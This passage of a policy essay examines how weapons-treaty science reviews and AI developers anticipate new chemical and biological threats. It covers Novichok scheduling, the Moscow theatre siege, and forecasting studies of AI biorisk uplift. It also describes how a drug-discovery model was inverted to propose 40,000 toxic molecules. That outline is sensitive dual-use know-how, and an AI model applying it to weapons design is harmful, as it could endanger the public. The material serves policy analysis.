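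The most important open question for the science body is whether consensus should govern its work too. Under the October 2025 draft, the experts would adopt their reports by consensus but include minority views. Including those views would be a sensible safeguard, because a single expert could dissent from a finding but not suppress it. At an event in August reported by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, speakers from existing advisory bodies said that openly recording dissent was often more useful than hiding it.

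The same draft would also require the Review Conference to choose the body's broad themes by consensus. This is more worrying, because a single government could keep an awkward subject off the list. By August, "by consensus" was still in brackets in several places. Russia withheld its agreement to some other paragraphs until delegates settled the one it cared about.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the members' annual meeting or the Review Conference should steer the new body. They disagreed about who should sit on the committee. Most of those who spoke wanted a fair geographical spread and gender balance, but the United States opposed including either in the text.

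Another argument was about whether experts should declare conflicts of interest. Canada pointed out that scientists do so routinely. Meyer asked what would happen if an expert lied, and whether members should blame the expert or the government that nominated him. Russia feared that governments would use groundless accusations to block experts, and India suggested making the declarations voluntary. A declaration would reveal that an expert owned shares in a biotechnology company, but it would have done little about a conflict like the one in 1980, which was a government's rather than its experts'.

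Some of the obstacles have nothing to do with science advice. The draft also covers verification, trade sanctions and a parallel body for scientific cooperation and aid, and delegates have kept the text on that body closely matched to the text on the science advisory body. A dispute over export licences could therefore block both.

Bencini warned on 21 August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to a United Nations transcript of that day's closing meeting. UNODA scheduled the Working Group's remaining five days of negotiation for 7–11 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates on the opening day that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess new science. Even if the delegates agree and the 2027 conference creates such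 a body, it will come 26 years after Britain suggested more frequent reviews.

### Twenty-seven months to change the schedules

After the Salisbury attack proved that the new nerve agents were a real danger, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months to add them to Schedule 1, even though the treaty has a standing board and an annual conference that can take decisions.

According to Kelle, Guatemala asked on 4 April 2018, a month after the attack, whether the incident might lead members to amend the schedules. Two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General draft the necessary decision. Kelle observes that governments making such calls did not fully understand that a member state had to submit a formal proposal. None did so until 16 October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted theirs, more than three months after receiving the Scientific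 Advisory Board's advice.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Attack to formal proposal | 4 March – 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| Proposal to Executive Council's approval | 16 October 2018 – 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Council's approval to adoption by all members | 14 January – 27 November 2019 | 317 |
| Adoption to entry into force | 27 November 2019 – 7 June 2020 | 193 |
| Total | | 826 |

The longest stage began after the Council approved the proposal, a decision Russia dissociated itself from but did not block. Under the treaty, members then had 90 days to object, and the change would have been adopted automatically if none did. Russia had submitted a rival proposal the previous November, which the Council voted to reject on 25 February because one of its five parts did not qualify for Schedule 1. On 9 April, 85 days after the Council approved the other proposal, Russia objected to it.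 Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal. Both proposals then had to wait for the annual conference that November.

Without the objections, the three countries' proposal would have gone through in mid-April 2019. The treaty requires another 180 days before a change takes effect, so the new entries would have applied from about mid-October, roughly eight months earlier than they did. The total delay would have been about 19 months.

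The extra eight months brought some benefit. Members adopted the two proposals by consensus after Russia modified its own, so Russia could not later say that others had imposed the new entries on it. Governments and laboratories could use the 180-day wait to prepare, and OPCW staff issued guidance on what each member would have to declare.

Sources differ on whether the change took effect on 7 June or 20 June 2020. Kelle gives the later date. He may have counted the 180 days from 23 December 2019, when OPCW staff issued a combined text of the two proposals.

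The response lag is twenty-seven months only if the count starts with the attack. If it starts in April 2011, when the Board discussed these agents, the lag is more than nine years, although it is debatable whether anyone had recognised the danger by then.

### Nineteen years to decide about chemicals that act on the brain

Some chemicals that act on the central nervous system, including anaesthetics and opioids such as fentanyl, can make people unconscious. Police and soldiers have sometimes hoped to use them to subdue people without killing them. But the same chemicals can stop a person's breathing, and nobody can control how much each person inhales from a cloud in a room.

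The United States gave an early warning about this kind of chemical in its science paper for the biological treaty's 1991 Review Conference. The University of Bradford lecture quotes a passage on bioregulators, natural substances that control processes such as sleep, mood and consciousness. American officials gave endorphins, the body's own opioids, as an example. They wrote that even a small imbalance could cause fear, fatigue or incapacitation, and that misuse could kill. Canada circulated a separate paper on the subject there.

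In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces filled the building with an aerosol containing a fentanyl-type drug before storming it. More than 120 hostages died, most from the effects of the drug.

Everyone now knew that a government had such a chemical and was willing to use it, but members disagreed about whether its use was legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, "including domestic riot control". One reading limits this exception to tear gas and similar irritants whose effects soon wear off. A looser reading also allows police to use stronger chemicals, provided the type and quantity suit the purpose.

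The first Review Conference opened six months after the siege, but neither it nor the next two settled the question. In 2014 Australia urged members to take up the legal question, and other governments gradually joined its call. On 1 December 2021 the annual conference decided that using these chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Eighty-five members voted in favour, 33 abstained, and ten, including Russia, voted against.

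States took just over 19 years to act after the siege, or 30 after the American paper. More frequent science reviews would have made little difference, because governments already had the information they needed. Some wanted to keep the option of using these chemicals, or at least did not want a formal ruling against it. In the dispute over the schedules, by contrast, no government openly defended using the new nerve agents, and members argued only about which chemicals to list and how to describe them.

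Voting rules mattered as well. Members of the chemical treaty try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide a question of substance. Under the biological treaty's practice of consensus, the ten opponents could have blocked the decision indefinitely. But a government that loses a vote may not feel bound by an interpretation it rejected. The decision is also narrow, covering aerosols but not, for example, injections or darts.

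### Calculating the average delay

If dangers are equally likely to emerge at any time, they wait on average half the review interval before anyone looks for them. Experts then need time to report what they found, and governments need time to respond:

average delay = half the review interval + reporting time + response lag

The same sum works for any scheduled check, including a developer's tests of an AI model.

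With reviews every 60 months, a new danger waits an average of 30 months for the next one. Adding 6 months to report and the 27-month response lag of the schedule amendment brings the average delay before states act to 63 months. For a danger that emerges just after a review, the delay would be 93 months. Annual reviews would cut the average to 6 + 6 + 27 = 39 months, about 70% of which would be response lag. Continuous review could remove only another six months.

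Six months is a rough figure for reporting time. The Board's reports came out about five months before the 2013 Review Conference, nearly seven months before the 2018 conference and just under three months before the 2023 conference. These figures exclude the time the Board spent writing.

The benefit of annual reviews depends heavily on how quickly governments respond, as these averages in months show.

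| Response lag | Review every five years | Annual review |
|---|---|---|
| 19 months (schedule amendment without the objections) | 55 | 31 |
| 27 months (schedule amendment as it happened) | 63 | 39 |
| 229 months (brain-acting chemicals, from the siege) | 265 | 241 |

Annual reviews shorten the delay by 24 months in every row. That is 38% of the delay if states act as quickly as they did on the schedule amendment, but only 9% if they act as slowly as they did on the brain-acting chemicals.

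The formula has some shaky assumptions. It supposes that nobody notices a danger between reviews, but in 2018 the attack itself alerted governments, so they did not have to wait for a review. The 27 months come from that case, in which the poisoning had created unusual pressure to act. Governments might well respond more slowly to a written warning about something that has not yet happened, which would make the true average longer than 63 months.

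It also assumes that a review catches every danger that exists at the time. If each review has only an even chance of noticing a danger, one review fails on average before another succeeds, which adds a full interval to the delay. The total rises to 123 months with five-yearly reviews but only to 51 with annual ones, so frequent reviews shorten the delay by much more when reviewers are fallible. This holds only if each review has an independent chance of noticing the danger. Reviewers who miss a secret weapons programme because they see only published research will probably miss it again the following year.

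More frequent reviews also have drawbacks. In February 2026 some delegates already thought the draft required too many reports from the new biological body. Experts who must write one every year have less time to study any subject closely, and governments may stop reading reports that change little from one year to the next.

Finally, the formula assumes that governments start to respond as soon as they receive a report. For the biological treaty, this depends on the unresolved dispute about the annual meeting. If members can act on each annual report immediately, the average delay falls to 39 months. If they must leave every decision to the Review Conference, they cannot act together on a danger reported in the first year of a cycle until the cycle ends, and the average stays at 63 months. Individual governments could use the extra warning to prepare at home, but the members as a group would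 respond no sooner than they do now.

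## How accurate the warnings have been

Frequent reviews and fast government responses help little if the warnings are wrong. The treaty record contains two clear misses: the 1980 paper that played down genetic engineering, and the 2012 report in which the Scientific Advisory Board could not assess the Novichok nerve agents.

The record also includes some hits, predicted dangers that did appear. A hit's usefulness depends largely on its lead time, the time between the warning and the event that confirms it. The 1991 American warning about the body's own opioids came eleven years before Russian forces used a fentanyl-type drug in the Moscow theatre siege. This is a partial hit, because the drug was synthetic and the American paper was about natural substances.

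The Board gave a more accurate warning in its 2012 report, which said that inspectors were poorly prepared for a poison outside the schedules. Five years and four months later, such a poison was used in the Salisbury attack. It was a Novichok, one of a group of chemicals that the Board had been unable to assess in the same report.

### The Board's statements on data and AI

The Board's record on AI is harder to judge. According to the OPCW's 2026 report on AI, the Board has been monitoring the technology for more than a decade, beginning with its 2012 review. This gives the Board too much credit, because its members concluded in 2012 that the drug industry's growing databases of chemicals posed no greater risk than the smaller ones of the past.

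The Board had good reasons. Drug companies had screened millions of compounds, which might have included prototypes for new poisons, but nearly all the results came from test-tube experiments, which may not reflect what a chemical does in a living body. Between the 1950s and the 1970s companies had screened only thousands of compounds, but tested a large share of them on animals. The Board also traced every nerve agent on the schedules to pesticide research between the 1930s and the 1970s. It thought that turning a new toxic compound into a weapon would take a major secret programme.

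In the same passage of the 2012 OPCW report, the Board described chemists screening virtual molecules on desktop computers, using shared data and software that was sometimes free. Nine years later, a drug company used much the same tools and data to propose new poisons. The Board's conclusion had covered the size of the databases but not what software might eventually do with them.

AI itself came up in July 2017 at "Innovative Technologies for Chemical Security", a three-day workshop in Rio de Janeiro described in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Workshop on Emerging Technologies* (2017). The participants were mainly interested in how new technologies could help to carry out the treaty. The Board had a similar focus in its April 2018 report. In the executive summary, reproduced by the OPCW, it listed AI among the fields that could help inspectors verify compliance. It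 also recommended that the Board and the OPCW's staff "continue to assess" AI, along with big data, forensic science, remote sensing and several other subjects.

The Board held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, just over four years after making that recommendation. It first named a specific danger in February 2023, when it advised the OPCW to closely monitor "the ease and speed" with which people could design new toxic chemicals outside the schedules and find ways to make them. By then, a company had already demonstrated the design step.

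In 2018 the Board identified AI as a subject to watch, about three years before the demonstration, which could count as a successful warning by a lenient standard. But the 2018 summary said that AI might be useful to inspectors, and gave governments little reason to prepare for its misuse. The 2023 warning was specific enough to act on, but it came after the demonstration.

### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

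The demonstration came out of a conference series the Swiss government started in 2014 to consider how new science might affect the two weapons treaties. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, organises the conferences with a security research centre at ETH Zurich. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) explains that speakers are asked what harm their own research could do, and that many had never considered this.

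Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines, was one of the invited speakers. Its staff later wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". To prepare their talk, they changed a model that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it favoured them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their target for predicted toxicity. These included known chemical weapons and unfamiliar molecules, many of which the software rated as more toxic than an established nerve agent. The company presented the result in 2021, and Urbina and colleagues published it in 2022.

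The experiment showed how quickly and cheaply people with the right skills could redirect a medical tool. However, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, points out that nobody made or tested any of the proposed molecules. The list included known weapons, which is some evidence that the model was searching among dangerous chemicals. But this is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had aimed it at chemicals of that type.

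They also left open how many of the molecules anyone could make, how long these would last in storage, and whether they would work as weapons. If, hypothetically, the predictions were right for one molecule in a hundred, the list would contain 400 real poisons and 39,600 other molecules, and the software could not distinguish between them. Someone would have to make and test them, which is the slow and dangerous work that the Board had in mind in 2012 when it wrote about a major secret programme.

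Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. She said that in past weapons programmes, what looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice, and that regulation might be premature until someone showed that the technology helped. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. The two views are compatible, because a tool can shorten the first step of development without making the later steps easier.

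Brackmann and colleagues point out that a would-be attacker would find the traditional agents easier to make than a new poison, because the methods are already known and partly published. This is probably right for most attackers, but it is less reassuring about a state laboratory that wants a poison outside the schedules, like the one used in the Salisbury attack. Brackmann and colleagues were also not entirely detached, since one of them had co-written the Urbina paper and their institutions ran the conference.

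The paper was very successful as a warning. In his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the company's chief executive, Ekins, lists the invitations that followed in 2022. White House officials wanted to discuss the work in March, and by June he had been invited to speak to the Australia Group and at the OPCW's workshop on AI. The Board's 2018 recommendation had produced nothing comparable in four years. A concrete result with a large number evidently persuades people more than advice to keep a subject under review, even when the number is only a count of predictions.

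Publicity can also give ideas to people who would misuse them. The company withheld details from the paper, Spiez Laboratory reviewed it before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. Ekins still asks in his slides whether publication "should have even happened".

### Mirror life

Scientists gave a much earlier warning about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary ones. In December 2024, 38 of them wrote in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread widely because few natural predators could consume them. They thought making one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for such work.

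Some of the people best placed to act on the warning had helped write it. Kate Adamala, one of its 38 authors, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. In June 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted an international conference on mirror life. Scientists acted on the warning quickly compared with the 27 months that governments needed to amend the chemical schedules, but the scientists were giving up something that did not yet exist, and they did not need 193 governments to agree.

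Nobody can say yet whether the warning about mirror bacteria was accurate. The estimate that making one would take at least a decade is partly testable, because a mirror bacterium in 2030 would prove it wrong. The claim that the organism would be dangerous is harder to test, because the only direct test would be to make it, which the scientists want to prevent.

### Possible false alarms

Around the time of the 1996 Review Conference, some people worried that research on human genetic diversity might one day help someone design a weapon that harmed only one ethnic group. Thirty years later, there is no public evidence of such a weapon. One biological reason is that most human genetic variation is found within populations rather than between them, so genes do not neatly separate ethnic groups.

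This concern came with no timeframe, so the absence of such a weapon so far doesn't show that it was a false alarm. Genetic knowledge has also grown enormously since 1996, so that absence is not very strong evidence about the next thirty years. We can conclude only that anyone who expected such a weapon within a decade or two was wrong.

Another concern, from around the 2006 Review Conference, was that nanotechnology would lead to molecular machines usable as weapons. The Board's later reports provide a rough check. In 2012 it rated the risk from nanomaterials as low and knew of none whose own toxicity would make it attractive as a weapon. By 2018, about twelve years after the concern arose, scientists were building tiny structures out of DNA, partly in the hope of developing molecular robots. The OPCW report describes this work as still at "a fundamental research stage" with few recognised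 applications.

Meanwhile, related technology had become useful for detection. Health workers in West Africa had used nanopore sequencers to detect Ebola. Reviewers looking only for weapons would have missed the part of the field that had progressed most.

3D printing shows how quickly a verdict can become outdated. Arms control experts had worried that people would evade export controls by printing equipment for making weapons. In September 2022 Brackmann and colleagues wrote that the technology had not developed in the way people first feared. Five months later the Board reported that manufacturers in many sectors had moved from printing prototypes to using printers in production, that the range of materials had grown considerably, and that the machines were becoming cheaper and easier to use. The two statements are compatible, but the second is a good reason to keep reviewing the technology.

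### Warnings and outcomes

The table scores the main cases, including one correct reassurance. In 2012 the Board thought it unlikely that anyone would use biological processes to make the traditional nerve and blister agents, and in 2018 it still saw no advantage in doing so.

| Date | Warning or judgement | Outcome | Lead time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Three governments: altered microbes unlikely to give states a compelling new motive for illegal weapons | Soviet programme already under way | None | Miss |
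| 1980 | Sweden: new agents "cannot be excluded" | Soviet scientists altered known agents | No date forecast | Cannot be scored |
| 1991 | United States: natural body chemicals could incapacitate or kill | Related synthetic drug used in Moscow, 2002 | 11 years | Partial hit |
| 1996 | Genetic research might allow ethnic targeting | No publicly known weapon | No date forecast | Cannot be scored |
| 2006 | Molecular machines might become weapons | Still basic research in 2018 | No date forecast | Possible false alarm |
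| 2012 | Board: investigators may face a poison outside the schedules | Salisbury, 2018 | 5 years 4 months | Hit |
| 2012 | Board: too little information to assess Novichoks | Salisbury, 2018 | None | Miss |
| 2012 | Board: larger chemical databases add no greater risk | AI model proposed possible new poisons, 2021 | None | Doubtful |
| 2012 | Board: biological production of traditional agents unlikely | Still no advantage in 2018 | Not applicable | Correct up to 2018 |
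| 2018 | Board: keep assessing AI | AI model proposed possible new poisons, 2021 | About 3 years | Right subject, no specific danger |
| 2023 | Board: watch how easily AI can design toxic chemicals | Already demonstrated in 2021 | None | Late |
| 2024 | Scientists: mirror bacteria could be catastrophic | None exists | At least a decade forecast | Too early to score |

A success rate calculated from this table would be misleading. The table lists cases that people remember, mostly because something dramatic happened afterwards. The detailed annex to the Board's 2018 report alone has about 350 paragraphs, many containing judgements that nobody has checked since. Most of those judgements were probably uncontroversial and correct, so counting them would raise the Board's score without showing much skill.

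Hindsight also changes what counts as a warning. The OPCW's 2026 history of its work on AI mentions the growing databases that the Board noticed in 2012 but omits the Board's conclusion that they added no greater risk. The omission need not be dishonest, since someone looking for the origins of a concern will naturally find the sentence that mentioned the subject and pass over the one that played down the risk.

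Vague wording makes accuracy harder to judge. In 2018 the Board noted that scientists were becoming better able to manipulate and interfere with the processes of life, and expected these abilities to grow "for the foreseeable future". It is hard to imagine an outcome that would prove this wrong. A prediction that something will happen again is also easy to get right. In 2012 the Board mentioned rising concern about terrorists using toxic chemicals, and by 2018 it could refer to confirmed cases. But a Japanese cult had already attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve agent in 1995.

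Secrecy can make a wrong forecast look right. Someone who checked the 1980 paper in 1988, a year before the first senior Soviet defector, would have found no proof of a weapon based on genetic engineering and might well have concluded that the three governments were entirely correct. Any judgement that a danger has not appeared is therefore provisional, particularly when the people who would know have a reason to hide it.

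Successful warnings are hard to score because, if governments and scientists respond and the danger never arrives, the result looks the same as a false alarm. If there are no mirror bacteria in 2045, it may be because the scientists who warned about them stopped their colleagues from making them, or because making them was harder than anyone thought. Counting every danger that didn't arrive as an error would score the most useful warnings as wrong.

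### A ten-year test in conservation

Nobody seems to have tested the treaty reviews systematically in this way, but conservation scientists have tested one of their own horizon scans. In 2009 William Sutherland, a biologist at the University of Cambridge, and his colleagues chose 15 emerging issues that they thought could affect wildlife and the environment. A decade later, *Ten Years On* (Sutherland et al., 2019) assessed what had become of each one.

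Within ten years, five of the 15 had become widely important, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Another six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three (20%) had not emerged. So 11 (73%) had at least a moderate effect.

That is a respectable result, and because the team had published the full list in advance, nobody could quietly drop the failures. But Sutherland led both the original scan and the assessment, and "moderate" leaves room for judgement. The figures also cover only the issues on the list, so they measure how often the scanners raised an issue that came to nothing, but not how often they overlooked one that mattered. Governments may also hide weapons work from arms control reviewers, a problem that wildlife researchers rarely face.

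### Forecasting what AI models can do

Forecasts about AI are easier to check when they name a test, a score and a date. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of this kind in a large study of AI and biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 said they had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

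The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then said when they expected AI models to acquire each of 13 abilities, and how each would change the risk. One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment.

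The median participant did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, models had probably also reached another of the 13 levels, on long written questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected the abilities in the study to appear between 2030 and 2040.

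An error of this size matters because the same experts thought the ability was dangerous. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if a model could match the top virologists. They also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also made their models hard to trick and the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

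These risk estimates are much harder to check than the dates. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still about 86%. Ten years without one would therefore hardly help anyone choose between the two figures, although one is five times the other. Forecasts of the steps that lead to a catastrophe can be checked much sooner than forecasts of the catastrophe itself.

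### Forecasting how much models help beginners

A follow-up study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found the opposite error. It tested forecasts of a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit group. In the trial, 153 beginners spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models available in mid-2025, some with biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters estimated what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

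| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the group with AI did no better. Only five people succeeded without AI and four of 77 with it, so the trial could not have detected a small effect. But it was large enough to count against the main forecast. The highest plausible value for the true success rate with AI was 13%, less than half the 27% forecast.

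The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. The 30 biosecurity experts did better than the virologists but worse than the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences noisy, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge.

In the two studies, experts underestimated how soon a model would answer difficult questions about laboratory work, and overestimated how much a model would help a beginner do the work. This suggests that they do not have a simple tendency to exaggerate or play down what AI can do. A better model scores higher on a written test immediately, but a beginner using it still has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026)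 found that AI could bring people with limited training up to or above expert level on biology tasks done at a computer. The difficulty in the Active Site trial was therefore probably more in the physical work than in the knowledge.

Learning the trial's result had a modest effect on the forecasters' risk estimates. Of the 65 who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which a quarter of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others, the median rose to 0.7%.

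In the earlier study, experts said the risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once a model matched the top virologists. A model had done so by the time of this survey, yet the new panel still gave a starting figure of 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the panel was different and its question also covered outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. Still, it suggests that what experts say they would believe after a future result is a poor guide to what experts will believe when it arrives.

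The panel also predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters may have overcorrected, because they had just seen a surprisingly low figure. That figure was based on four successes with models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked them about events in which AI caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that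 AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and less often mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

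If the forecast had used the looser wording of a treaty review, such as a warning that governments "may increasingly restrict" advanced AI, the order would have counted as an impressive success, predicted two days ahead. The panel's stricter question leaves the forecast open until 2030, and some people will think the question misses the point. But everyone can agree on what happened and whether it met the condition, which isn't true of most of the warnings since 1980.

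## Choosing capability thresholds for AI models

A capability threshold works only if people can later agree on whether a model has crossed it. This is hard because developers set thresholds before they know what the next model will be able to do or which tests will still challenge it. The Chemical Weapons Convention posed a similar problem because it had to cover poisons that nobody had made yet. It bans toxic chemicals based on their intended purpose and also gives inspectors a list of specific chemicals to check. AI developers have arrived at much the same combination.

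### The current thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The lower threshold concerns known types of weapon. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

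OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

| Threshold | Who could use the model | What they could do with it | Developer's planned response |
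|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and use it | Filters on dangerous content, access controls and protection against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design, test and use a new weapon without recruiting a leading specialist | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers |
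| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle of a biological one | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

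The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single level for this kind of misuse. A model reaches that level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

All three companies define their thresholds by what someone could do with the model, not by a test score. The thresholds resemble the general purpose criterion, which covers poisons its drafters did not foresee. A model that helped a beginner in a way that no test covered would still cross the threshold. Developers also have an advantage over weapons inspectors because they only have to establish ability, not intent.

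The wording of these thresholds is vague, however. Anthropic's lower threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help", and OpenAI's High threshold on whether its assistance is "meaningful". A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the High threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. That is a tenfold increase, but 999 out of 1,000 novices would still fail. If 50,000 people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from five to 50, but if only ten tried, there would probably be none either way. Two honest assessors could therefore agree on the measurements but disagree about whether the model meets the threshold.

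A threshold also depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold assumes a world with only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each model with the previous one and never find a significant change. If every new model raised a novice's chances by 20%, five models would multiply them by about two and a half. But a fixed date becomes harder to use every year, because volunteers in an experiment have today's internet and cannot easily be limited to what was online in 2021.

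### Tests that models outgrow

Developers test whether a model has crossed a threshold by giving it specific tasks. These tests have the same strengths and weaknesses as a schedule of named chemicals, in that other people can check the results but the tests cover only what their designers thought of. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

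Many of these tests are now too easy for models. Explaining its February 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. The company could no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low, though the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. An easy test is mainly useful while models fail it, since failure suggests that they lack something a weapon-maker would need. Once they all pass, the test cannot distinguish a model that would help in a laboratory from one that only knows what is in textbooks.

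Developers then look for harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists questions on virology and laboratory troubleshooting alongside newer tasks, such as predicting what an altered protein will do. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a test OpenAI added in November. The model has to estimate how likely each of 21 experiments was to support a hypothesis. The results come from seven academics and are unpublished, so a model cannot have memorised them. The sample is small, though. If each result counted as one yes-or-no question, someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 of the 21 right about 9% of the time.

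OpenAI has also accepted a gap in its coverage by using the results of biological evaluations as an indicator for chemical weapons. It gives priority to biological evaluations because biological weapons could do more harm. The priority is sensible, but a model can have dangerous chemical abilities without biological ones. The drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 toxic molecules in 2021 was a specialised chemistry tool and would have failed a virology test.

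In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests it had named in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was still far enough from the thresholds, because predefined tests might miss new risks or be too strict. This was a reasonable response to a fast-changing subject, but it made the policy harder for outsiders to check. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic gives no specific list of the evaluations that will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

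The chemical treaty offers a way to combine the two. Its schedules settle the easy cases, and the general purpose criterion covers the rest. A developer could announce that a particular test result will count as crossing the threshold unless the developer publishes good evidence that the model has not crossed it. A model that fell short of that result would not automatically be safe, just as an unlisted poison is not automatically legal. The developer would have to replace the named tests often but could keep the same threshold.

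### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on the gap between tests and real uplift. It reports the Active Site trial of 153 novices, whose result the forecasters got wrong. Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial and ran it between June and August 2025.

People with access to AI models were no more likely than people without it to complete all three core tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that gap fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

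The trial would have been a better guide for officials than the virology test, because it measured something much closer to what the thresholds describe. An official who saw only the score of OpenAI's o3 model on the virology test might have expected beginners with AI to do very well.

The trial still could not settle whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. It had only nine complete successes across the two groups, so a rough calculation gives a range for the effect of AI from a nine-point drop in the percentage who succeeded to a six-point rise. A six-point rise would have almost doubled the success rate, which might well count as significant help. The participants were also beginners working on their own for eight weeks. A small group with more training, more time and a serious motive might get more out of the same model, though the group would also face obstacles that the trial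 did not include, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.

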